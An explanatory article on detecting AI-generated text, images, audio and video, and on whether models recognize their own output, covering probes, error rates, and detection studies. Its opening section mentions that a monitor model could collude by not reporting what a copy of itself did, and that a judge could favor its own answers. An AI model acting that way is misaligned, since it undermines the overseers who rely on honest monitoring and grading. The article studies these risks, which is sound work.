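# Can AI systems recognize AI-generated content, including their own?

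## What counts as recognition, and how it is scored

AI-generated content is text, images, audio or video that a machine-learning model produced, wholly or in part. Teachers, editors and banks want to detect it, and AI systems now do much of the detection. AI systems also read each other's output when nobody has asked who wrote it. Developers use language models as judges, which grade models' answers, and as monitors, which review other models' actions for errors or harm. A judge that recognizes its own answers could favor them, and a monitor that recognizes a copy of itself could fail to report what the copy did, which is a form of collusion. How serious either risk is depends on what kind of recognition the model has, and people use "recognition" to mean several different things.

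### Models, activations and probes

Most of the systems in question are foundation models. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Center for Research on Foundation Models, 2021) introduced the term for large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt, or use as they are, for many tasks. In its basic training, called pretraining, a language model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Post-training then turns this predictor into an assistant that takes turns with a user. Neither stage needs to teach the model to distinguish human writing from machine writing, so where a model can do it, the ability may well be a by-product.

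Inside the model each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers that often runs to thousands of entries. The vector passes up through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the state after layer ℓ as a running sum, which in simplified notation is:

h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

Here h_0 is the token's starting vector. The attention terms bring in information from other tokens, and the MLP terms (multi-layer perceptron, a small network inside each layer) transform each token's vector separately. These vectors are the model's activations, or its representation of the input. Image and audio models work in much the same way on patches of a picture or slices of sound.

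A few thousand numbers mean nothing to a human reader, so researchers fit a linear probe to them, a tool that Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced. The probe computes

score = w · h + b

where w holds one weight for each entry of h, the dot means "multiply entry by entry and add up", and b is a fixed offset. Take a toy model with three numbers per token. If h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1, 0.5, −2) and b = 0.3, the score is 2 − 0.5 − 1 + 0.3 = 0.8. A positive score might stand for "machine" and a negative one for "human", and a standard squashing function can turn the score into a probability, here about 0.69.

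A researcher chooses w and b by running material of known authorship through the model, recording the activations, and adjusting w and b until the scores separate the groups as well as they can. The model's own weights don't change, so a model used this way is called a frozen encoder. A text yields one vector per token, so the probe also needs a way to produce a single score for the whole text. The simplest version in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) scores every token and takes the average.

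A more complex classifier would usually be more accurate, but it might do so by computing the answer itself from scattered information in the activations, in which case its accuracy is weak evidence of what the model had represented. Barez and colleagues advise using the simplest probe that works and checking it against a control task, in which the researcher trains the same kind of probe on randomly labeled inputs. A probe that does nearly as well on random labels gets its accuracy largely from its own capacity.

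### Which question about authorship

The most common question is whether a person or a machine made the item, but much real writing is a mix of both. One student might draft an essay and have a chatbot polish it, while another takes an outline from the chatbot and writes every sentence unaided. *ARB* (Perrone and Romano, 2026) separates the origin of the content from the origin of the final wording, and *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar line between ideas and prose. Two detectors can disagree about the polished essay and both be right if they define "AI-generated" differently.

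Attribution is the task of naming the model that made an item. Its difficulty depends on the list of candidates and how specific the answer must be. Random guessing among ten equally represented models is right 10% of the time, while guessing without a list is almost never right. A model that mistakes a company's small model for its large one gets the model wrong, but would still be correct if the task were only to name the company.

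In a self-recognition test, a model has to identify its own writing. A tester can show it two texts and ask which is its own, or show it one and ask whether it wrote it. The single-text prompt in *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026) informs the model that half of the sample responses were its own, and then asks, "Is this response your original output?" In a new conversation, a language model usually has no record of having produced the text. *AwarenessBench* (2026) therefore calls the task "amnesic authorship attribution", which relies on statistical regularities in the text.

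In principle, a model could recognize its own text by identifying which model wrote it, provided it also knows which model it is. A model without that knowledge might spot the style of a certain laboratory's systems very well and still answer "not mine" because it doesn't know that it is one of them. A model can also pass a test of self-recognition without recognizing its own writing. *AwarenessBench* pairs each model's continuation of a passage with the human original, so a model can succeed by recognizing machine prose in general. The comparison must include texts by other models to show that a model can tell its own writing from theirs.

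In reinforcement learning, text that the model itself generated is called on-policy, and text from anywhere else, whether a person, a web page or another model, is called off-policy. A chat model reads a conversation as turns labeled as the user's or its own, but the labels don't always match who wrote the text. A developer can put foreign text into the model's own turn, which is called a prefill, or paste the model's own writing into the user's turn. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) varies authorship and placement separately. A test that doesn't do so can't distinguish a model that recognizes its own writing from one that simply relies on the turn's label.

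### Signal, behavior and answer

If a probe on a model's activations separates that model's texts from everyone else's, the activations contain information that correlates with authorship, but this doesn't show that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues point out that a probe may have picked up a feature that only correlates with the property of interest (for machine text, this could easily be length or formatting). They add that later layers may never use the information, which can be left over from earlier processing.

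A probe on model A's activations can pick out A's texts without showing self-recognition. If a probe on model B's activations picks them out equally well, both probes are detecting a style that any capable reader could learn, and the result doesn't depend on A's relation to its own writing.

A change in behavior is evidence of a different sort. The tester gives the model texts from various sources, asks nothing about who wrote them, and measures what the model does differently. It might award its own answers higher grades. Or it might become more certain about what comes next, which is the measure Asvin G. and Lindsey use. They compute the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities,

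H = −Σ p ln p

in units called nats. A model that is sure of the next token has an entropy of 0. One that is split evenly between two tokens has an entropy of ln 2, about 0.69 nats, and an even split among ten gives about 2.3. If entropy is consistently lower on the model's own text than on comparable text by others, the model is processing the two differently. But low entropy has other causes. Asvin G. and Lindsey note that memorized text lowers it too, and nobody would say that a model which can recite a famous speech takes itself for the speaker.

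Researchers can connect a probe's signal to behavior by interfering with it. In amnesic probing, which Barez and colleagues describe, the researcher deletes from the activations whatever lies along the probe's direction w:

h̃ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

and then lets the model carry on. (The subtraction leaves a vector on which that probe can no longer tell one text from another.) If the behavior changes, the deleted information was probably contributing to it, though imperfect deletion can damage neighboring information as well. If nothing changes, the result is hard to read, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere. A related method, activation patching, copies the relevant part of the activations from one run into another and checks whether the output moves in the expected direction.

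Finally, researchers can ask a model, "Did you write this?" The answer can mislead in both directions, although it seems to be the most direct evidence and is what most people mean by recognition. If a model claims every well-written text as its own, it will score above chance whenever its texts are better written than the others, even without recognizing them. Conversely, a model whose training made it wary of claiming authorship may answer "no" even when it has recognized its own text.

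*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives a small, exact example of the second case, adapted here to authorship. The model scores each possible answer and reports the one with the higher score. "Not mine" always scores 0, while "mine" scores −1 when the text is the model's own and −2 when it isn't. The model therefore answers "not mine" every time, yet anyone who can see the scores can sort the texts perfectly by checking whether "mine" got −1 or −2. So even consistently wrong answers don't show that the information was absent, and the model may never report what a perfect probe can detect. "The model recognizes its own text" therefore covers three claims, each of which needs its own experiment.

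### Error rates and base rates

Whatever the task, a detector usually gives each item a score, and someone picks a threshold above which an item counts as machine-made. The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of machine-made items that score above the threshold. The false positive rate is the share of human-made items that do. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen machine-made item scores higher than a randomly chosen human-made one. Suppose two machine texts score 0.9 and 0.4, and two human texts score 0.5 and 0.2. The machine text scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. A detector that guesses at random gets 0.5, and one well below that usually scores human items higher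 than machine ones.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still be useless at a low false positive rate. If two of 100 human texts score higher than every machine text and the other 98 score lower, the AUROC is 0.98. But a 1% false positive rate allows only one false alarm, so the threshold must be above the lower of those two human scores. That puts it above every machine text's score, and the detector catches nothing. For this reason, Perrone and Romano use recall at a 1% false positive rate as their main figure and AUROC as a secondary one.

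The rarer AI-generated items are, the lower the false positive rate needs to be. Suppose 100 of 10,000 documents are AI-written and a detector catches 97 of them. At a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags 99 of the 9,900 human documents, so slightly more than half of the 196 flagged documents are human-written. At a rate of 0.01%, it flags about one human document, and roughly 99 in 100 flags are correct. Desai and colleagues measured the lower rate for one Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, though the result rests on a single false flag among 9,687 English texts.

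The general rule, which *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) gives for image detectors, is

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

where precision is the share of accusations that are right, π is the share of machine-made items in the pile (the base rate), and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The base rate can swamp everything else. With the detector at its 1% setting, 99% of accusations would be right if half the documents were AI-written, and only about 9% if one in a thousand were. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) works a harsher case, with 100 AI-written essays in 10,000 and a 5% false positive rate. The detector there catches 95 of the 100 and wrongly flags about 495 human essays, so an accusation is right about 16% of the time. A student who hears that "the detector is 95% accurate" has learned very little about the chance that a flagged essay came from a machine.

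Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor guide when one group is much larger than the other. A common alternative is balanced accuracy, which *DetectAnyLLM* (2025) defines as the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate (the share of human-made items correctly left unflagged). This gives both groups equal weight, whatever their sizes. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) describes a weakness of this measure in medical screening, where a detector with high balanced accuracy can still overwhelm its users with false alarms if true cases are rare. In the example of the 10,000 documents, cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.01% raises balanced accuracy only from 98% to about 98.5%, but the share of accusations that are wrong falls from half to about one in a hundred.

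Balanced accuracy is especially useful in tests of self-recognition. Suppose ten models each write 100 texts, and we ask one of the models whether it wrote each text. If it always answers "not mine", it is right on 900 of the 1,000 texts, or 90%. *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses 90% as its baseline. A model that correctly claims 60 of its own 100 texts and wrongly claims 90 of the other 900 scores lower, at 87%, even though 40% of its claims are true, compared with 10% for random claims. Its balanced accuracy is 75%, compared with 50% for the model that always answers "not mine".

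## How image encoders separate generated pictures from photographs

A linear probe on a frozen image encoder works well for separating generated pictures from photographs. Even when trained on the output of a single image generator, the probe can detect images from generators that appeared only after the encoder was trained. Researchers broadly agree on this result but still disagree about the reason. The probe may respond to a trace that diffusion models leave in all their images. The encoder may also have learned what AI images look like from the many that were already on the web.

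### From pixels to a score

The detector resizes the image to the encoder's input size, often 224 by 224 pixels. The encoder cuts the image into patches, passes them through its layers and returns a feature vector, a single list of numbers for the whole image (768 in a common version of the encoder CLIP). A linear probe then turns the vector into a score between 0 and 1. *SSAFE* (2026), a detector of this kind, labels the image fake if the score is at least 0.5. The probe has so few adjustable numbers that it trains quickly and has little capacity to memorize the quirks of one generator.

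CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images. Its training moved each image's vector toward the vector of its own caption and away from those of other captions. MetaCLIP is trained the same way on different data, while DINOv3 learns from images alone. None of these encoders was designed to separate photographs from generated images.

In *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, Ojha, Li and Lee (2023) first tested a conventional detector, a whole network trained on 720,000 images to tell photographs from the output of ProGAN. ProGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older type of generator. When tested on images from a diffusion model, a newer type that builds a picture by removing noise step by step, the detector correctly classified 99.6% of the photographs but only 3% of the generated images. It had learned to detect the marks of GANs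 and classified everything else as real, so Ojha and colleagues call the "real" class a sink.

Ojha and colleagues left CLIP's weights alone and worked with its feature vectors. They classified each new image either by giving it the label of the nearest vector in a bank of known examples or by using a linear probe. With only ProGAN's images to learn from, both methods were right at least 81% of the time on diffusion models and other unseen types of generator, compared with 53–58% for the conventional networks. When they trained the whole of CLIP on the same images, its accuracy averaged 61% over all their test sets, compared with 81% for frozen CLIP with a linear probe. Freezing alone wasn't enough, since frozen encoders trained on ImageNet, a much smaller collection of labeled photographs, did poorly.

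Cozzolino, Poggi and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar of AI-generated Image Detection with CLIP*, showed that the method needs few examples. They used a generator to make a new picture from each photograph's caption, then fitted a linear classifier to the CLIP vectors of the pairs. Both pictures in a pair show the same kind of scene, so the classifier couldn't rely on differences in subject matter. With ten pairs, it reached AUROCs above 85 (out of 100) on GANs and diffusion models. With 10,000 pairs, plus compressed and resized copies, it averaged 90.0 over 18 generators, compared with 84.2 for the best competing detector.

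On commercial generators such as Midjourney and Firefly, the version without the altered copies had an AUROC of 80.5, but with the threshold at 0.5 it classified only 52.6% of images correctly. It ranked the images fairly well, but the threshold was in the wrong place. To choose a better one, a user would need some images from the generator in question, and in practice the generator is often unknown.

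The 2023 study also gave a first hint of what CLIP was detecting. Generators leave fine, regular patterns in their images, and many detectors rely on these patterns. Shrinking a generated image to a quarter of its resolution erases them. On these shrunken images, a detector that had scored a perfect 100 fell to between 42 and 46, while the best version of the CLIP detector stayed above 91. Cozzolino and colleagues suggested that CLIP relied on "higher-level semantic features", meaning what the picture shows. Three of them later tested this and came to a different view.

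### When the file format gives the answer away

A high score can also come from how the test was assembled. GenImage, a standard benchmark with images from eight generators, takes its photographs from ImageNet. Those photographs are JPEG files, which discard fine detail to save space. The generated images are PNG files, which keep all the detail.

*Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) showed that detectors learn to associate JPEG compression with real photographs. A network trained on GenImage's Midjourney subset correctly classified 80% of genuine photographs in PNG format, 95% after light JPEG compression, and 100% after heavy compression. Compression made the files more like the photographs in the training set without adding any evidence that a camera had taken them.

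Detectors can also use image size to tell the two apart, because each generator in GenImage produces images of one fixed size while the photographs vary. When Grommelt and colleagues removed both differences from the data, two standard networks became more than 11 percentage points more accurate on generators they hadn't been trained on. So relying on these differences inflates a detector's score on a flawed test and also keeps it from learning the traces that carry over to new generators.

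When photographs and generated images are in different file formats, degrading them can appear to improve detection. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) describes a detector whose AUROC on GenImage rose under heavy JPEG compression. The photographs were already JPEG files, so at first they lost less information than the generated images did.

Many developers now train detectors on matched pairs, each made up of a photograph and a machine-made version of it with the same content, size and format. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reduce the Artifact Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* that if one process makes all the fakes, the detector still learns the marks of that process. They made one set of fakes by passing photographs through an autoencoder (a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it), and another with a GAN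 that restores degraded images. Detectors trained on the first set were better at detecting images from diffusion models, while those trained on the second were better at detecting images from GANs. Simply mixing the two sets didn't reliably combine their strengths.

### One generator in training, ten in testing

Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva report the most informative results in *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (August 2026). They trained linear probes on 162,000 images from the open generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 and as many photographs, all from the corrected version of GenImage. They tested the probes on photographs from a separate collection and images from ten generators, nine of which were not used in training. The table gives AUROCs for some of the encoders. OpenCLIP is an open version of CLIP, Firefly is Adobe's generator, and PixelDiT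 is a diffusion model that works directly on pixels.

| Encoder | Average of ten generators | Stable Diffusion 3 | Firefly | PixelDiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 84.9 | 87.9 | 89.5 | 83.6 |
| MetaCLIP 1 | 92.6 | 82.2 | 85.1 | 95.1 |
| MetaCLIP 2 | 96.9 | 93.6 | 92.9 | 96.8 |
| DINOv3, base size | 89.6 | 79.6 | 73.2 | 97.3 |
| DINOv3, large | 94.1 | 81.1 | 76.9 | 98.9 |
| DINOv3, 7 billion parameters | 98.8 | 96.2 | 92.2 | 100 |
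| DINOv3 with light fine-tuning | 99.5 | 98.7 | 97.4 | 100 |

Newer and larger encoders do better on average, but their scores can be much lower on some generators. The large DINOv3 encoder scores 98.9 on PixelDiT but only 76.9 on Firefly, where the much older OpenCLIP reaches 89.5. One of the smaller DINOv3 versions (not in the table) falls to 64.2 on Firefly. Even the 7-billion-parameter encoder, which scores at least 99.6 on eight of the ten generators, drops to 92.2 on Firefly. Someone who tested it on only a few generators could easily miss this drop.

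Ordinary damage to the image files had little effect on detection. Cozzolino and colleagues compressed, shrank and blurred the test images and added noise to them. Balanced accuracy for the largest encoder stayed roughly level even at a JPEG quality of 55, which visibly degrades many pictures. Strong blur and noise made it miss more generated images, but false alarms remained rare. The researchers call the false alarm rate "almost negligible", but whether it is depends on the use. The detector classified 97.9% of photographs correctly, so in a set of 10,000 images that included 9,900 genuine photographs, it would wrongly flag about 208 of the photographs. Detection is harder still for pictures in circulation and photographs with local edits.

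Studies disagree about the light fine-tuning in the last row of the table. The method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds small trainable matrices to an encoder and leaves the original weights in place. Cozzolino and colleagues got their best result with it, but *Simplicity Prevails* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) found that it reduced accuracy. On GenImage, one LoRA setting lowered the accuracy of DINOv3 from 96.4% to 92.8%, and that of Perception Encoder, another model trained on captioned images, from 93.8% to 76.1%. Zhou and colleagues think the encoder overwrites general knowledge as it adapts to a single generator. The training data may also be part of the explanation. They appear to have used GenImage in its usual form, in which the photographs are JPEGs and the fakes are PNGs, and an encoder that can adapt has more scope to learn the difference between file formats as a shortcut.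 Neither study tested this.

### What the probe responds to

If the probe relied mainly on mistakes in the scene, such as a sixth finger or a shadow on the wrong side, it would stop working as generators improved. To test whether it did, Cozzolino and colleagues needed generated images with the same content as real photographs.

They got them from the way Stable Diffusion works. It doesn't operate on pixels directly but on a latent, a compressed version of the image. One half of an autoencoder turns pixels into a latent, and the other half turns a latent back into pixels. New images begin as a latent of pure noise, from which a network called the denoiser removes a little noise at each step. In the DDIM procedure (denoising diffusion implicit models), a step from noise level t to noise level τ is

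x_τ = √(1 − β_τ) · x̂ + √β_τ · ε̂

x̂ = (x_t − √β_t · ε̂) / √(1 − β_t)

Here β measures the amount of noise at each level, from 0 (no noise) to nearly 1 (almost all noise). The denoiser estimates the noise in x_t as ε̂. Removing that noise gives x̂, an estimate of the clean latent, and the first line then adds back the smaller amount of noise for level τ.

No denoising step is random, so the same formula can also run from a photograph toward more noise, which is called DDIM inversion. The inversion is only approximate, so fully inverting a photograph and then denoising it often produces a picture of something slightly different. Cozzolino and colleagues therefore stopped partway, at a depth they call k, and denoised from there.

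They did this for 1,000 photographs with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1. Up to about half the full depth, two standard measures of similarity stayed nearly level, and the copies looked almost the same as the originals. The probe's score nevertheless climbed fast and passed 0.5 at small depths. The autoencoder can't explain this. In a separate check, the detector still judged 95.5% of photographs to be real after they had gone through the autoencoder with no denoising at all, against 97.9% before. The denoising steps must add something that the probe detects, and it can't be a mistake in the scene, because the scene hasn't changed. (Inversion could in principle leave marks of its own. Cozzolino and colleagues think the probe is unlikely to respond to those, since it never saw inverted images in training.)

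Zhou and colleagues also found that their frozen probes rarely flagged photographs that had only been passed through an autoencoder, which they count as a defect. The probes flagged at most 17% of these images, and usually far fewer, while a specialized detector trained on such images caught between 68% and nearly 100%. Whether the probes are wrong depends on what "AI-generated" means, because a network computed every pixel of these pictures but the scene is still the one the camera recorded.

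In a second analysis, Cozzolino and colleagues tested which spatial frequencies carry the added traces. Any image is a sum of patterns at different frequencies, with broad changes of light and color at the low end and edges and texture at the high end. They took each photograph and its near-identical copy from Stable Diffusion 2.1, at 0.4 of the full depth, and exchanged frequencies between them. A hybrid with the copy's low frequencies and the photograph's high ones still counted as fake. The reverse hybrid tended to count as real, although all its fine detail came from the generator. Replacing only the copy's coarsest band, from 0 to 0.05, with the photograph's was enough to change the verdict from fake to real. The pattern held for DINOv3, with and without LoRA, and for MetaCLIP 2.

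This explains why the probes are robust, since compression and shrinking mostly destroy high frequencies. It also explains why, in the 2023 result, CLIP's detector still worked without the fine patterns. There was other evidence at coarser scales, which need not have anything to do with what the picture shows.

In the third analysis, Cozzolino and colleagues measured how varied the regenerated latents are. They cut the latents into blocks and computed how much variance lies along each of D independent directions. If λ_j is the variance along direction j, then

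p_j = λ_j / (λ_1 + … + λ_D)

ED = exp(−Σ p_j ln p_j)

ED is the effective dimensionality, and its exponent is the same entropy formula as before, applied to shares of variance instead of next-token probabilities. Two directions with equal variance give an ED of 2. If one has 90% of the variance, the ED is about 1.4, because the data nearly lie on a line. The ED of the regenerated latents fell with depth to a minimum at about three quarters of the full depth, then partly recovered. Their variance also fell. Diffusion seems to reproduce the main directions in which photographs differ but lose some of the others.

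This last finding is weaker evidence about the detector than the other two because it concerns Stable Diffusion's latents, not the features the probe receives, and the study doesn't show that the probe uses the lost variety. All three analyses also use only two closely related versions of one generator. The probe works on PixelDiT, which has no autoencoder or latent, but Cozzolino and colleagues say it may use different cues there. They also have no mathematical description of the traces.

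### Whether encoders learned from AI images on the web

Zhou and colleagues propose that encoders represent these traces because they learned them from examples. Links to two large sites for AI images multiplied from 2023 onward in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, so encoders trained on recent web data have probably seen many generated pictures.

Zhou and colleagues drew part of their evidence from matching images with words. An encoder trained on captions places images and phrases in the same space, so researchers can find the phrase nearest to an image without training a probe. The team collected 3,000 pictures from a Midjourney forum in late 2025. For the original CLIP of 2021, the nearest term was "urban". For MetaCLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, it was "midjourney_images", followed by "AI generated". These two encoders were evidently trained on AI images with captions that described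 them as such. Developers can use these associations to build detectors. *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) starts a probe's training from the vectors of phrases that describe real and AI-generated images.

DINOv3 was trained without captions, so the test for that encoder compared two versions with the same architecture. One was trained on 1.7 billion web images and the other on 493 million satellite images, which presumably included no generated ones. With a probe on top, the web version reached 96.5% on GenImage and the satellite version 70.6%. On a harder set of AI images, the satellite version detected only 12% of the fakes.

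The paper says at one point that this "proves" the role of exposure, but elsewhere it says it makes no definite causal claim, which is the better reading. An encoder trained on satellite images hasn't seen AI pictures, but it also hasn't seen faces, kitchens or dogs from ground level, so it may fail because everything in the test is unlike its training data.

One of Zhou and colleagues' own results contradicts the strongest version of their view. SigLIP 2 came out in 2025 but learned from data collected in 2022, and it doesn't connect AI images with the words for them. A linear probe on it still reached 94.5% on GenImage and 97.3% on a set of ten more recent generators, where DINOv3 reached 97.2%, though it fell well behind on pictures from social media and forums. The CLIP model that Ojha and colleagues used is also older than Stable Diffusion.

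The August 2026 study allows a sharper test because two of its ten generators are newer than the encoders. DINOv3 and MetaCLIP 2 date from the summer of 2025, while PixelDiT appeared in November 2025 and Scale-RAE in January 2026, so neither encoder can have trained on images from these generators. The largest DINOv3 scored 100 on both, and MetaCLIP 2 scored 99.5 on Scale-RAE and 96.8 on PixelDiT. Both generators also differ considerably in design from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the only generator whose images were used to train the probes.

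So the encoders haven't just memorized the look of each generator. Exposure may still help, since an encoder trained on many images from earlier diffusion models could become sensitive to something that later ones share. The low-frequency traces that Cozzolino and colleagues found are consistent with this. But exposure is unlikely to be the full explanation, because within the DINOv3 family, where the web data are much the same, the average AUROC rises from 89.6 to 98.8 with encoder size.

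Settling the matter would require training the same encoder twice on the same web data, once with the AI images removed. Zhou and colleagues consider this too expensive. A clean comparison may also become harder, since *Fully AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025), a survey of the field, warns that AI images could increasingly contaminate the training data for future encoders.

### Reconstruction error as a sign of familiar output

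Another family of detectors uses the generator's own machinery. Wang, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *DIRE for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, started from the idea that a diffusion model should reproduce a generated image more accurately than a photograph. Their method runs DDIM inversion all the way to noise, denoises the result, and compares the outcome with the original pixel by pixel:

DIRE(x) = |x − R(I(x))|

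where I is the inversion and R the reconstruction. Whatever comes back is an image of the kind that the model can produce. A generated image was of that kind already and should return with little change, whereas a photograph gets pulled toward the nearest thing the model can make. Wang and colleagues trained a network on these difference images and reported 99.9% accuracy across eight diffusion models.

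Although the idea was sound, the published detector did no better than chance when Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer (2024) ran it on new images in *AEROBLADE*. The cause was again the file format. The software had saved the difference images of photographs as JPEG and those of generated images as PNG. When Ricker and colleagues converted the second group to JPEG as well, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 50%. They then took 1,000 difference images, all from generated pictures, and converted half of them to JPEG. The detector separated the two halves almost perfectly, although only the format distinguished them. Later work in this line has had to rule out the same problem. *A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2026) kept the original mix of formats in its main experiments, but reports that its detector still worked after a second round of training on PNG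 files only.

Ricker and colleagues rescued the idea by simplifying it. AEROBLADE leaves out the denoiser and passes the image only through the autoencoder:

Δ(x) = d(x, D(E(x)))

E compresses the image, D rebuilds it, and d measures how different the rebuilt image looks from the original. The detector repeats this with several autoencoders and calls the image generated if the smallest error is low enough. It needs no training. On seven generators, its average precision (where 1 is perfect) was between 0.978 and 0.999. Adding many denoising steps, as DIRE does, made detection worse. The detector has difficulty with flat, simple pictures such as logos, because an autoencoder rebuilds them well whether or not they are generated.

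Testing how well a generator's autoencoder rebuilds an image is the closest image-based equivalent to a model recognizing its own output. Ricker and colleagues checked which of three autoencoders rebuilt each image best, and for images from Stable Diffusion and Kandinsky it was the generator's own in essentially every case. But a low error identifies only the autoencoder, so the method can't distinguish Stable Diffusion 1.1 from 1.5, which share one. Midjourney's autoencoder isn't public, but Stable Diffusion 2's was the best match for more than 99% of Midjourney images, which suggests that the two products have similar components. The generator itself doesn't recognize anything, because a researcher computes the error and the generator's behavior doesn't depend on it.

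*Low, High, and Semantic-Level Vision-Language Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) lists two general drawbacks of reconstruction methods: running a diffusion model for every image is slow, and performance depends on which model does the reconstructing. AEROBLADE avoids the first drawback but not the second, and a generator like PixelDiT has no autoencoder for it to match. AEROBLADE relies on autoencoder traces that probes on frozen encoders mostly ignore, so combining the two approaches might improve detection. A similar combination helped in the 2023 study, where Cozzolino and colleagues combined their CLIP detector with one that looks for fine-grained traces and the average AUROC rose from 89.4 to 93.0.

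## Speech, video and pictures found in circulation

The frozen-encoder method also works for speech and video, at least on standard test sets, which mostly contain clean output from known generators. Material in circulation has often passed through several platforms and phones, and sometimes only part of it is synthetic. Detectors do much worse on this material, although for images the size of the drop depends heavily on where the test pictures came from.

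### Speech encoders

The usual speech encoders learned from unlabeled recordings. In Facebook's wav2vec 2.0, one network turns every 320 samples of the waveform into a vector, and a second adds information from the rest of the recording, as *Wav2DF-TSL* (2025) explains. At the common rate of 16,000 samples per second, that makes one vector every 20 milliseconds. XLS-R extends this approach to 436,000 hours of speech in 128 languages. WavLM also learned to remove noise, which according to *Profiling the Voice* (2026) makes it less sensitive to background sound.

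Ali, Adupa and colleagues (2026), in *A SUPERB-Style Benchmark of Self-Supervised Speech Models for Audio Deepfake Detection*, froze 20 speech models and trained the same kind of small classifier on each. They reduced a recording to a single vector:

v = (1/T) Σ_t P(Σ_ℓ α_ℓ h_ℓ,t)

Here h_ℓ,t is layer ℓ's vector at time step t, the weights α_ℓ set how much each layer counts, P shrinks the result to 256 numbers, and the outer sum averages over all T time steps. The training data came from ASVspoof 2019, a standard collection of genuine and synthetic speech.

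Speech researchers usually report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes missed equals the share of genuine recordings flagged. Lower is better, and guessing gives 50%. The table shows this rate, in percent, for three of the encoders and for a plain frequency breakdown of the sound with no encoder.

| Features | ASVspoof 2019 | ASVspoof 5 | In-the-Wild | Deepfake-Eval-2024 |
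|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLS-R | 2.0 | 14.4 | 20.1 | 45.4 |
| WavLM Large | 2.3 | 17.5 | 24.3 | 49.7 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 7.7 | 20.0 | 40.5 | 55.8 |
| No encoder | 42.8 | 49.8 | 48.4 | 47.1 |

The encoders make a large difference on the first two collections, though XLS-R's result on ASVspoof 5 may overstate its ability, since that collection derives from a corpus XLS-R was trained on. On recordings that circulated in 2024, none of the 20 models had an error rate below 40%. But the classifiers were trained only on speech synthesizers from 2019, so the last column doesn't show that the encoders lack the information needed to detect newer fakes. A classifier trained on newer fakes might detect them using the same encoders.

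Newer training data help, but only with the generators they cover. Ge, Wang and Yamagishi (2026), in *What Do Deepfake Audio Detectors Hear?*, trained the encoder along with the classifier on recordings that mix speech with background sounds, either of which could be genuine or synthetic. When only the speech was fake, their XLS-R detector had equal error rates of 4.6% and 4.1% on two sources of fake speech that were in the training data, and 36.7% on a podcast-style generator that wasn't. Two detectors built on an audio language model, Qwen2-Audio, did worse on that generator, at 41.5% and 49.5%.

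When the background was fake too, XLS-R's error on the podcast-style speech fell to 16.3%, apparently because the detector could use the synthetic background instead of the voice. So when a detector correctly labels a recording as fake, that doesn't show that it found anything wrong with the voice.

Ge and colleagues also muted one band of frequencies at a time. For fake speech, muting the lowest band, below 0.8 kHz, raised the XLS-R detector's error the most, from 21.2% to 32.5%. For fake background sounds, muting the highest band raised the error the most, from 9.5% to 26.2%. Detectors built on the encoder of Whisper, a speech-recognition model, depended much less on the low band for speech. The choice of encoder therefore affects which evidence a detector uses, though some of the added error may arise because the filtered recordings are unlike the training data.

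### Changes between video frames

A detector that scores each frame of a video as a separate picture ignores how the frames follow one another. Encoders trained on video often do no better than image encoders, although they should be able to use this information. *Rethinking the Readout* (2026) attributes this to the last step, in which the usual method compresses each frame into one vector and loses small local changes. The paper's method instead tracks how the vectors for individual patches change from frame to frame. It adds only about 0.5 million trainable parameters, and with the video encoder frozen it reached an AUROC of 95.28 out of 100 on AIGVDBench, a benchmark of generated video.

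Zheng, Suo and colleagues (2025), in *D3*, dispense with training altogether. Their method looks at changes in the rate of change, which for a feature x at frame t is

a_t = x_{t+1} − 2x_t + x_{t−1}

If a feature takes the values 1, 3, 5, 7, it rises by 2 each time, so every a_t is zero. If it takes the values 1, 3, 4, 8, it rises by 2, 1 and 4, so the values of a_t are −1 and 3. D3 measures the spread of these values over a clip by their standard deviation. According to *RobustSora* (2025), D3 beat earlier methods by 10.39% in mean average precision on the benchmark GenVideo.

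Generated videos seem to be more regular than real ones. *MTOR* (2026) found less variation over time in them on three different measures. *EA-Swin* (2026) plotted the path that each clip's frames take through the representation space of the video encoder V-JEPA 2. The paths of real clips were irregular and varied, while those of generated clips were smoother and drifted toward the same regions. These plots reduce many dimensions to two, which can distort distances, so they are weaker evidence than *MTOR*'s measurements. Real videos can also be very regular, such as a steady shot of a quiet room, and generators may well lose this trait as they improve.

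### Deepfake-Eval-2024

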